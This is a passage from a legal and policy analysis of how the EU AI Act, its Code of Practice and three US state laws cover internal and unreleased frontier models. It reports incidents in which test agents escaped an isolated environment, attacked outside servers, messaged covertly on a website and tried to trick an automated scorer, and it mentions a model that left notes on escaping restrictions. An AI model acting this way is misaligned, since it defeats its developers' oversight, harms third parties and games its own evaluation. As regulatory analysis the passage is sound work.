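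On a looser reading, testing takes place in real-world conditions whenever the system under test acts on the outside world. This reading fits the purpose of the exception better. It would also support the Commission official who said that the Act becomes applicable after an escape, but only in part, because losing an exemption does not place a model on the market.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the July attack, may be easier to classify. Article 2(8) covers only testing before a model is first placed on the market, so if OpenAI had already released the model in the Union, running later tests in a laboratory did not by itself make them exempt.

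Article 2(8) requires research and testing exempt from the AI Act to comply with other applicable Union law, and Recital 25 adds recognised ethical and professional standards. For example, an exempt test that exposed Europeans' personal data could still breach the GDPR.

### When testing becomes use

For AI systems, the development exemption ends when the developer puts the system into service, that is, supplies it for first use for its intended purpose. Pistillo argues that if a provider means to deploy a system internally, internal deployment is its intended purpose. On this reading, the exemption for the staff assistant ends when employees first use it to do programming that the company needs.

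Suppose engineers in Dublin give a new version of the assistant 500 old software bugs for which they already have the fixes. This is testing, because they learn how good it is and nobody uses its code. The next week they give it current bugs and add its fixes to the company's software. They are still recording its mistakes, and the company may call this a trial, but it is now relying on the assistant's work. Reliance is the better place to draw the line between testing and use, because otherwise a developer could postpone the Act for as long as it kept collecting feedback.

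The Act's definition of testing in real-world conditions supports this. Such testing involves using a system for its intended purpose, and it does not count as putting the system into service if the developer meets the Act's conditions. A trial on real work may therefore count as putting the system into service if the developer has not met them. The testing regime is designed for high-risk systems, so the developer of an ordinary coding agent seems to have no approved way to run a long trial on live work and have it count as testing.

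The definition refers to *first* use, with no minimum amount, so one engineer's experiment on one live bug could start obligations for a whole system. A developer could object that it should not. Regulators may in practice ignore isolated uses, but the text gives no threshold for how many.

It is also uncertain how much of the work before that point is exempt. Apollo Research's December 2025 summary treated planning, the initial training of a base model and the later training that refines it as outside the Act. By May 2026, Pistillo thought Article 2(8) might cover only some of these activities. The article's wording, "any research, testing or development activity", supports the broader reading.

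This means the test model can be dangerous and still be exempt. OpenAI set the exercises in the July evaluation only to measure the agents' ability, so the agents could do serious damage before anyone began using them for their intended purpose. A developer could therefore finish every test that worried the critics before the Act's duties began, and those duties would begin only if it released the model or started using it for its intended purpose.

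The research model would pass from testing to use much sooner. Testing ends once the developer runs experiments the model designs and trains products on data the model generates, even if engineers keep improving it. If the engineers then gave a colleague in Dublin regular access, the developer could no longer rely on the exemption in Article 2(8) and would have little chance of qualifying for the one in Article 2(6).

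Only the developer is likely to know when that stage began. Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6 groups testing with use, as "provisional internal use and evaluation", and separating the two would require records of what employees did with each snapshot.

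## EU duties that reach back before release

A developer that plans to sell a model in Europe can have EU duties before the first sale. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development until the developer places the model on the market. But developers of the most capable models must meet one duty while the model may still be in training, and other duties cover risks that arise during development. Product law has a milder version of this, since the maker of an industrial press must assess the machine's risks before supplying it.

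These duties apply only if the EU AI Act covers the model. For a model used only inside the company that built it, that depends on the disputed meaning of "placing on the market".

### Notifying the Commission during training

Under Article 52 of the Act, a provider must notify the Commission when a general-purpose model meets the threshold for systemic risk, normally 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. The provider has at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. According to a recital, providers can know this before training ends because they plan such training and allocate the computing power in advance. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts.

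Suppose a developer plans a training run of 6 × 10^25 operations over 90 days at a constant speed. The developer knows from its own plan that the model will cross the threshold, so the two weeks for notifying the Commission begin when it settles the plan, perhaps before day 1. If only the crossing counted, the notice would be due by day 29, two weeks after the model crosses the threshold on day 15. In both cases, the Commission learns of the model well before customers do.

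A developer that plans to keep its model internal can argue that it is not a provider and owes the Commission no notice, because the Act defines a provider by reference to placing a model on the market. The Commission could then know about every large model meant for European customers and about none of the others. It would still know about a model whose developer gave notice and later decided against release, but it would get late notice of an internal model whose developer decided late to release it.

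The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk when the provider has not notified it, including after an alert from its Scientific Panel, which the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* describes as a body of 60 independent experts. The panel could flag such a model, but it would first have to know about it.

### When a model's life cycle begins

Under the guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage in which it learns from a vast body of data. The life cycle also covers everything the developer later does to the model, before or after release, including further training and making snapshots for staff to try out and helpful-only copies for testers.

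Article 55 sets out the extra duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately look for weaknesses and ways to misuse it, and they must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. The mention of development is the best support in the articles for the claim that the duties reach back before release.

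It is unclear how these duties fit with the exemption for development in Article 2(8). On a narrow view, the exemption suspends every duty until release, and the provider must then show that it dealt with the risks of development. On a wider view, a developer that intends to release a model has the life-cycle duties from the start of training. The guidelines support the wider view, and continuous assessment would make little sense if it could begin on release day. The narrow view fits the words of the exemption better. On that view, a developer whose model causes damage during training has not yet breached Article 55, but it may later struggle to show that it managed the risk.

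### What the Code of Practice requires during development

Article 55 is short. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

A company that signs the chapter writes a Framework, a document describing how it will assess and reduce risks. Under Measure 1.2, it then assesses each model throughout the model's life cycle. It must complete a full assessment before release, but it also runs lighter evaluations earlier, at points it sets in advance. Kwon and Casper list the kinds of change that can prompt these lighter evaluations: more training compute, more inference compute (the computing power a model uses while it works) or new affordances, meaning tools and permissions. New affordances matter most for internal models, because a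 coding agent can become more dangerous without further training if engineers let it launch training runs or change live software.

Measure 4.2, the strictest provision, lets a signatory proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, for instance with stronger safeguards. This could halt a training run or internal use as well as a launch, which is close to what critics of release triggers want. But under Measure 4.1 the signatory defines its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. Kwon and Casper warn that a company could describe its internal environment as a lower-risk setting that needs weaker safeguards. OpenAI had described the test environment for its July evaluation as highly isolated, but its agents got out of it.

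The Code also covers the use of AI to build AI. Appendix 1.3 lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, alongside abilities such as evading human oversight. For each model it releases, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report. Under Measure 7.1, the report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Under Measure 7.3, it must also outline how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

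These provisions could give European regulators some information about the research model that never leaves the United States, though they would not bring it under the Act. If the model generated training data for a product sold in Europe, the product's Model Report would have to describe how the developer trained the product and on what data. The Code accepts a high-level description, so a sentence or two might be enough. The AI Office might learn that the research model exists and what it is for, but not how dangerous it is.

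### What the provider decides for itself

The Model Report is due only when the provider places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that when a model stays internal, regulators mainly receive the Framework. They can read how the company says it assesses its models, but not the results for the model its staff are using.

After release, Measure 7.6 requires a provider to update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as access to more tools, has materially undermined its earlier case for the model's safety. But the provider judges what is material. Suppose engineers train a model on the company's own code every week and connect it to another tool each month. As Kwon and Casper point out, the provider could call each change immaterial even though together they have transformed the model. The Code limits this drift for a signatory's most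 capable models on the market by requiring a report update at least every six months, but a model that is not on the market has no report to update.

### Who signed

Signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. According to Arab48, the Commission's published list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that covers development and internal use.

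A company that refuses to sign the Code still has the duties in Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to sign or to comply with the Code's three chapters in another way. But the Act does not contain the Code's rule against proceeding while risks are unacceptable, or its duty to describe a model's use in building other models. Meta could argue that Article 55 requires less than the Code does, and nobody has tested this in court yet.

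### Reporting incidents before release

Commitment 9 of the Code covers serious incidents throughout a model's life cycle. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due within five days of the company learning that its model was involved. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators would hear of such a breach even if the developer never released the model, though that holds only if the Act covers the model.

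OpenAI told the Commission about the attack on Hugging Face. A Commission spokesman confirmed on 23 July, three days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, that the Commission had received a notification, according to the Spanish news agency EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Anthropic also briefed the Commission after finding that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, but the officials were better placed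 to know when the notification arrived.

It is less clear that OpenAI had to report. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch is a member of the Scientific Panel. It may have mattered that GPT-5.6 Sol, which may already have been on the EU market, played a small part in the attack.

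Independent researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claims about the flaw. The European Commission confirmed that it had received no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a French-language news report. OpenAI had also not reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

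The Act requires reports of "serious" incidents without undue delay, but Euractiv notes that it is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. That may be right, though a company could also have stayed silent because it thought the Act did not cover the models involved.

### The AI Office's powers

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents and information, evaluate a model, require corrective measures and restrict the model's availability in the EU. Mondaq puts the maximum fine at 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The office was also taking on 38 more people, according to the Associated Press report *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*,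 published by WSOC-TV.

Until then, regulators had depended on the access companies offered. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, The Decoder reported. By late July Anthropic had allowed the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to analyse Mythos, the partner-only model, but was still negotiating testing terms with the Commission.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, gives the Commission a much stronger position. When it orders access to a model, it can ask for the source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. It can ask for all the access that the provider's employees have, and more. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would let the company trace what the evaluators do. For a released model, these powers might extend to internal copies without customer safeguards, since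 the guidelines treat those copies as the same model.

In urgent cases the Commission can impose interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The example in the regulation is stopping a provider from making a model available on the market. That order would have little effect on a model the provider isn't offering to anyone, although the Commission could try to order a different measure.

The AI Office can use these powers on an internal model only if it knows the model exists. Its new whistleblower tool may help, because people who work with model providers are among the few who would know about such a model. They can use the tool to report possible violations securely, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

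### The first requests for information

Mondaq dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 29 August 2026. Mätzler gives 24 August, as does Wright (2026) in the law-firm newsletter *AI Round-Up*. The earlier date must be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

The office sent two sets of questions. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules and summarise their training data. A smaller group, which the Commission has not named, received questions about safety and security. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that these covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators and how they monitor use once a model is public. Arab48 links the figure of 30 to the security questions,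 but Euractiv and Mondaq link it to copyright.

Theft and outside evaluation matter as soon as a model exists, so answers on those subjects could reveal something about practices before release. The questions on monitoring are about models already available to the public. The requests were also mild. Mätzler reports that each was titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that does not answer gets a second request before it risks a fine.

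In October Virkkunen also said that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that get out of control. The guidelines and the Code support her claim that the Act's rules cover a model's life cycle, at least for models on their way to market. Her office is now asking about harder cases. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 9 October she told the Scientific Panel that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The panel met that day to discuss loss-of-control incidents and AI that improves itself.

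The AI Office's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic is the closest the Commission has come to acting on unreleased models. Constantin cites a Euronews report, which her outlet had not verified, that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the office found them insufficient. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, a German news report, stresses that the Commission had found no breach.

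### The test model

If the developer of the test model has signed the Code and plans to release the model in Europe, it would have notified the Commission around the start of training, and its Framework would say when it evaluates the model. The hacking exercises would be part of that evaluation, so the duty to evaluate a model for systemic risk is also a reason to run the kind of test that went wrong in July.

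Under Measure 4.2, a signatory with warning signs like those OpenAI's staff had by early July should reassess whether the risk is acceptable before it continues testing. OpenAI, which had signed the Code, restarted its evaluations three days after its agents disabled an internal server. It may have thought the risk was acceptable or that the Code did not apply.

Whether OpenAI had duties under the Act before release could depend on what it planned to do with the model. In July, EFE reported that the company had described the more advanced of the two models as pre-release. OpenAI later said that it had never intended to release that model. A developer with a pre-release model must notify the Commission, assess the model throughout its life cycle and report serious incidents. Read literally, the Act imposes none of these duties if the developer never intends to release the same model, and only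 the developer can document its intentions.

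## State laws that name internal use: California, New York and Illinois

Under the EU AI Act, an unreleased model's legal status can depend on what its developer plans to do with it. Those plans matter less under laws passed in California, New York and Illinois, which apply to developers that train very large models. Some of the duties in these laws explicitly cover internal use, but the main duty to inform the public still begins with release.

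California's law came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. New York and Illinois adopted most of its wording, so much of what is true of California's law is also true of theirs.

### Who has duties in California

California's SB 53, as reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run intended to use that much computing power, even if it has no customers and doesn't plan to find any.

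The EU's threshold for systemic risk is one-tenth of California's. A developer that trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations could have to notify the European Commission, but that training run would not make it a frontier developer in California unless it did, or planned to do, more than 4 × 10^25 operations of further training on the model.

The definitions leave a small gap during training. A company counts as a frontier developer from the first day of training, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If a half-trained model caused an accident, its developer could argue that it was not yet a frontier model.

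Most duties on internal use fall only on large frontier developers, whose gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But a company that uses its models only internally may have no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, for example, could in principle train a model above the compute threshold and use it for years without becoming a large frontier developer. It would have to report serious incidents, but not write a safety framework or tell the state how it used the model.

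By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that "large frontier developer" covers developers with ample resources. Spending on computing would probably measure resources better than revenue does.

### Duties that begin with release

California's SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a model that only outside testers can access has not been deployed under the law.

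Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Smaller developers' reports need only give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions, the company's website, and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can put all of this in the system card they would probably publish anyway.

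A model that never leaves the company never needs such a report.

### Duties on internal use

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework applies to all its frontier models, released or not, and SB 53 lists ten topics it must address. Four of them matter most for unreleased models:

- reviewing risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally";
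- securing the weights of unreleased models against insiders as well as outsiders;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition covers risks from developing or storing a model as well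 as from using or deploying it, so it includes dangers that exist before anyone has used the model for work.

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it approaches reviewing a model before using it, and then to follow that description. It does not directly require the review itself. A company that promises little can therefore comply by doing little. Because a demanding framework creates legal obligations, company lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording. New York's version leaves slightly less room for vagueness because the framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic.

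Every three months, a large frontier developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. The office must limit access to officials with a specific need to know. The public can read how a company says it manages internal risks, but cannot obtain the summaries under the state's public-records law.

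The word "any" weakens this duty because the sentence requires the company to summarise the assessments it has made, but not to make one. A company that made none in a given quarter would have nothing to send, and would break the law only if its framework had promised an assessment.

All frontier developers, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can file reports too. The reporting form must include whether the incident was associated with internal use.

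### Whistleblowers and penalties

An employee may be the only person able to tell the state that an internal model is dangerous. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees" who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report these concerns anonymously inside the company, send monthly updates to the employee who reported, and share the reports with directors and officers quarterly.

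Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer who investigates a misbehaving agent would probably qualify, but a programmer who notices something odd while using the staff assistant would not. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations. If a covered employee shows that retaliation contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

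Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties. These reach $1 million per violation when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially misleading statement about its risks or breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers face no civil penalty under the Act, even if they conceal an incident. For a company that barely counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, compared with up to 3 per cent under the EU AI Act.

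### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending text is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the Illinois General Assembly published as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy, lists 6 July 2026 as the signing date, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

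The three laws share their definitions of a frontier developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. The main differences are these:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Already in force | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statements and incident reports: 1 January 2027; framework and audits: 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after it has reason to believe so |
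| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or as the developer specifies | Quarterly, or as the state office agrees | Quarterly, or as the developer specifies with the state agency's agreement |
| Disclosure statement identifying the developer | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

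The penalty figures for Illinois, and its start date for incident reports, come from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor.

New York's disclosure statement has the earliest trigger in the three laws. From January, a large frontier developer must have a current statement on file and have paid its share of the office's costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York. The penalty for failing to file is up to $1,000 a day. The statement lists the company, its owners and its contacts, but not its models, so the state will learn which companies might have a dangerous internal model but not whether any of them does. Illinois has a similar rule.

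New York's Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, while California's SB 53 has no equivalent limit. If a Californian company trained an AI assistant for its staff in Virginia and no one in New York used it, New York's Act would probably not cover the assistant.

New York's office may pass the confidential internal-use summaries to other government bodies. California's Act lets officials forward incident reports and whistleblower reports but does not list the internal-use summaries, so those may go no further than the Office of Emergency Services.

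Illinois' largest addition is an annual audit. A qualified outsider with no financial interest in the developer must check whether it has complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor can see unredacted documents and whatever else the work reasonably requires, though the developer may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version. Because the framework covers internal use, an auditor could find that engineers began relying on a model before the company did the review it had promised.

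Illinois and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. The two states therefore differ less than *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, suggests when it says these Illinois rules go beyond California's. Illinois differs more clearly from New York, whose Act has no whistleblower rules. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits over breaches of their Acts. California has no such express bar, and it lets covered employees sue over retaliation.

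### Three gaps

In January 2026, before Illinois acted, Kwon and Casper published a paper identifying three gaps in how AI laws handle internal use. The laws are unclear about which internal uses they cover, they assess systems at fixed points although the systems keep changing, and regulators cannot find out for themselves what companies are running. Of the laws they studied, Kwon and Casper consider SB 53 and the RAISE Act the most explicit attempts to address internal use, but they find all three gaps in both.

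The coverage is unclear mainly because neither state defines "extensively". The word could refer to how long staff have used a model, how many of them use it, how closely it is connected to other systems, or how much the company relies on its output. If three researchers use a model to design every major experiment, its use might be extensive by the last measure but minimal by the others. Since each company writes its own framework, it can choose the measure that suits it. However, the word applies only to the topic on reviews before use, not to the duty to manage catastrophic risk from internal use.

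Kwon and Casper illustrate the second gap with a system that its developer assesses in January. Throughout February, engineers fine-tune it daily, connect it to new tools and change how staff work with it. By March it may be able to do far more than the January assessment showed. But the developer decides which changes matter, as under the EU's Code of Practice, and may have judged each day's changes too small to count. No rule requires a new disclosure until the quarterly summary is due.

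Even that date may help less than it seems to. If the January assessment is the latest one, a summary sent in April can truthfully describe the January system. The quarterly duty produces a regular report, but only the company's framework can require a new assessment. A framework could do so after a set amount of additional training, or whenever a model gains a permission such as launching training runs, but the states left that choice to the companies.

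The third gap is a lack of information. Regulators receive summaries, not test results or logs, and Kwon and Casper find nothing in either law that would let regulators check a summary against the system it describes. They also point out that a regulator needs facts about a company's computing power and models to establish that a law applies, but often can't demand those facts until it has done so. New York's disclosure statements help identify the companies. Incident reports and whistleblowers reveal failures, but not the ordinary operations that preceded them.

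Regulators don't have to rely only on the companies' word, though. A false summary can lead to a penalty, an employee can contradict it, and a lawsuit by the attorney general could bring the underlying records into court. Illinois' audits are the best answer so far to the information gap because, unlike these three checks, they don't depend on someone first having a reason for suspicion. They would do less to address systems that keep changing, because the auditor examines compliance once a year and need not test any model.

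### Trusting companies and checking them

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, takes a more favourable view of SB 53. It argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policies, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious harm. On its account, SB 53 addresses this dilemma by producing evidence about risks that can inform better laws later. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims.

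The Act's text supports the first half of that description better than the second. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives summaries, but the Act does not give it a right to inspect a model, run its own tests or demand the evaluations behind a summary. The European Commission can do all three with a model that the EU AI Act covers.

Singer and colleagues accept that the law is unfinished. They think its effect will depend on early decisions about which companies it covers, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort information about incidents. They also say that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government is told enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Such automation would happen mostly inside companies.

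Some of the people behind the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, as the report discloses. Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, is at OpenAI. These moves are a reason to check the report's optimistic claims about verification against the text of the Act, though they do not refute its argument.

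### The four cases under SB 53

The partner-only model is deployed from the day its first partner can use it, however few partners there are. The companies that Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview were using it to find flaws in their own software, not evaluating it for Anthropic. A transparency report was therefore due by the time they got access, and a system card can serve as one.

The staff assistant is not deployed, so it needs no transparency report. Its developer, if large, must still manage catastrophic risks from using it and summarise any assessment for the state. Daily use by the company's programmers would be extensive on almost any reading, so the framework should also describe a review before that use begins. Such a review could resemble the 24-hour one Anthropic held before giving staff Mythos Preview. SB 53 applies to the developer wherever its staff are, even if some of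 the programmers work in Dublin.

SB 53 covers the research model, which EU law probably does not. The model is above the computing threshold, its developer uses it internally, and the developer's framework must address the possibility that it gets around oversight. But the Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes much of what worries critics about such a model. If the model secretly doubled the pace of a company's AI research while doing exactly what its developer asked, that would not be a catastrophic risk. If it sabotaged its successor, the developer would have to consider the sabotage only to the extent that it could contribute to mass casualties or very large property damage.

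Suppose the developer distils the research model into a smaller one and sells only that. The Act counts computing power used to fine-tune an earlier model, but does not mention power used on a model whose output serves as training data. The smaller model could therefore stay below the threshold and launch without a transparency report. The large model would not need a report either, because it stays inside the company, so the public would see the framework but no information about either model.

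Some of the framework applies to the test model before it has done any productive work. The developer must already have ways to protect its unreleased weights, measure dangerous abilities and respond to incidents. Testing may not count as "internal use", however, so the quarterly summary may not mention the test model. If the model escapes, the developer has to report it only if the escape meets the definition of a critical safety incident.

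### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators instead. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that it was "far from clear" whether the attack triggered a duty to report under any of the three state laws.

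SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

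Nobody was hurt in the attack, which rules out the incidents that require injury. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but that alone is not enough. The agents also carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which the definition of catastrophic risk lists, but nothing suggests that they caused close to $1 billion of damage. The more natural reading is that the catastrophe has to happen, though one could argue that a catastrophic risk materialises whenever a model does one of the listed things, however small the harm.

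The remaining kind of incident is deception, the only kind that requires no actual harm. The Act excludes deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get past its controls. OpenAI could say that its agents were in an evaluation, but ExploitGym tests hacking, not whether models would deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion probably does not apply.

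The other conditions are harder to meet. The agents escaped their isolated environment and exchanged messages on a server they were not supposed to use for messaging, but breaking a rule is not always deception. METR's finding that they attacked mainly to learn how to trick the automatic scorer is better evidence of a deceptive aim. However, a scorer measures performance and may not count as one of the developer's "controls or monitoring". The conduct must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. An attack by some 700 agents on another company's servers might well do so, but the Act gives no way to measure the increase. Both Snow's answer and the opposite one are defensible.

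An OpenAI model in internal use reportedly left notes on escaping restrictions, which may fit the definition better. If the model wrote them during ordinary work, the evaluation exclusion would not apply, but it would still be debatable whether leaving notes is a deceptive technique.

The definition also omits the danger METR listed first. If a foreign government copied the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would not have to report the theft as such unless someone was injured. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers uses a wider definition that includes theft resulting in property damage, but that definition helps determine which employees are protected, not what companies must report.

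If the attack had qualified, California's 15-day reporting period would have run from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, to 4 August. New York's 72-hour period would have ended on 23 July if that law had been in force. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July, before either deadline. A formal report would have given officials some facts in confidence, but the public would have learned less from it than from the announcement, because such reports are exempt from disclosure and California's yearly summary of them, due from January 2027, will be anonymised.

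### Enforcement and proposed changes

Even if no report was due, the attorney general could sue OpenAI for breaking its own framework, which is a separate violation. He does not appear to have done so over the attack. A watchdog group had already accused OpenAI of violating SB 53's framework requirement when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported in February. OpenAI said it believed it was complying and that a passage in the model's safety report clarified ambiguous language in its framework. State officials would not confirm or deny an investigation.

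That dispute concerned a released model, whose published safety report outsiders could compare with the framework. They could not have done this for an internal model.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from circumventing internal controls. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Engadget dates the company's opposition to 2024, which suggests that it was opposing an earlier bill, SB 1047, since legislators proposed SB 53 only in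 January 2025.

The amendment would extend the law to the stage at which the July attack began. But it closely matches that attack and leaves out some of the critics' concerns, such as stolen weights or a model that sabotages research inside the company. OpenAI's public wording is also about monitoring, which would have helped in July only if staff had acted on the early warning signs. A duty to report any escape from a test environment, even if no one is harmed, would address Snow's objection more directly.

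Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have accepted his original proposal, SB 1047. Newsom vetoed that bill and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In September, Wiener joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the New York and Illinois laws, in asking the leading companies to negotiate a common framework for pacing AI development and to let third parties verify it (KTVU, 2026, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*). They proposed this because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not want it to replace legislation.

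## Release as the trigger in China and in US federal policy

The laws of California, New York and Illinois are unusual in mentioning internal use. China's 2023 rules on generative AI explicitly exclude it, and the US federal government has mostly acted on models that had reached users or were about to. A bill in Congress would go further than any of the three state laws, but it might override them.

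### China's rules for public services

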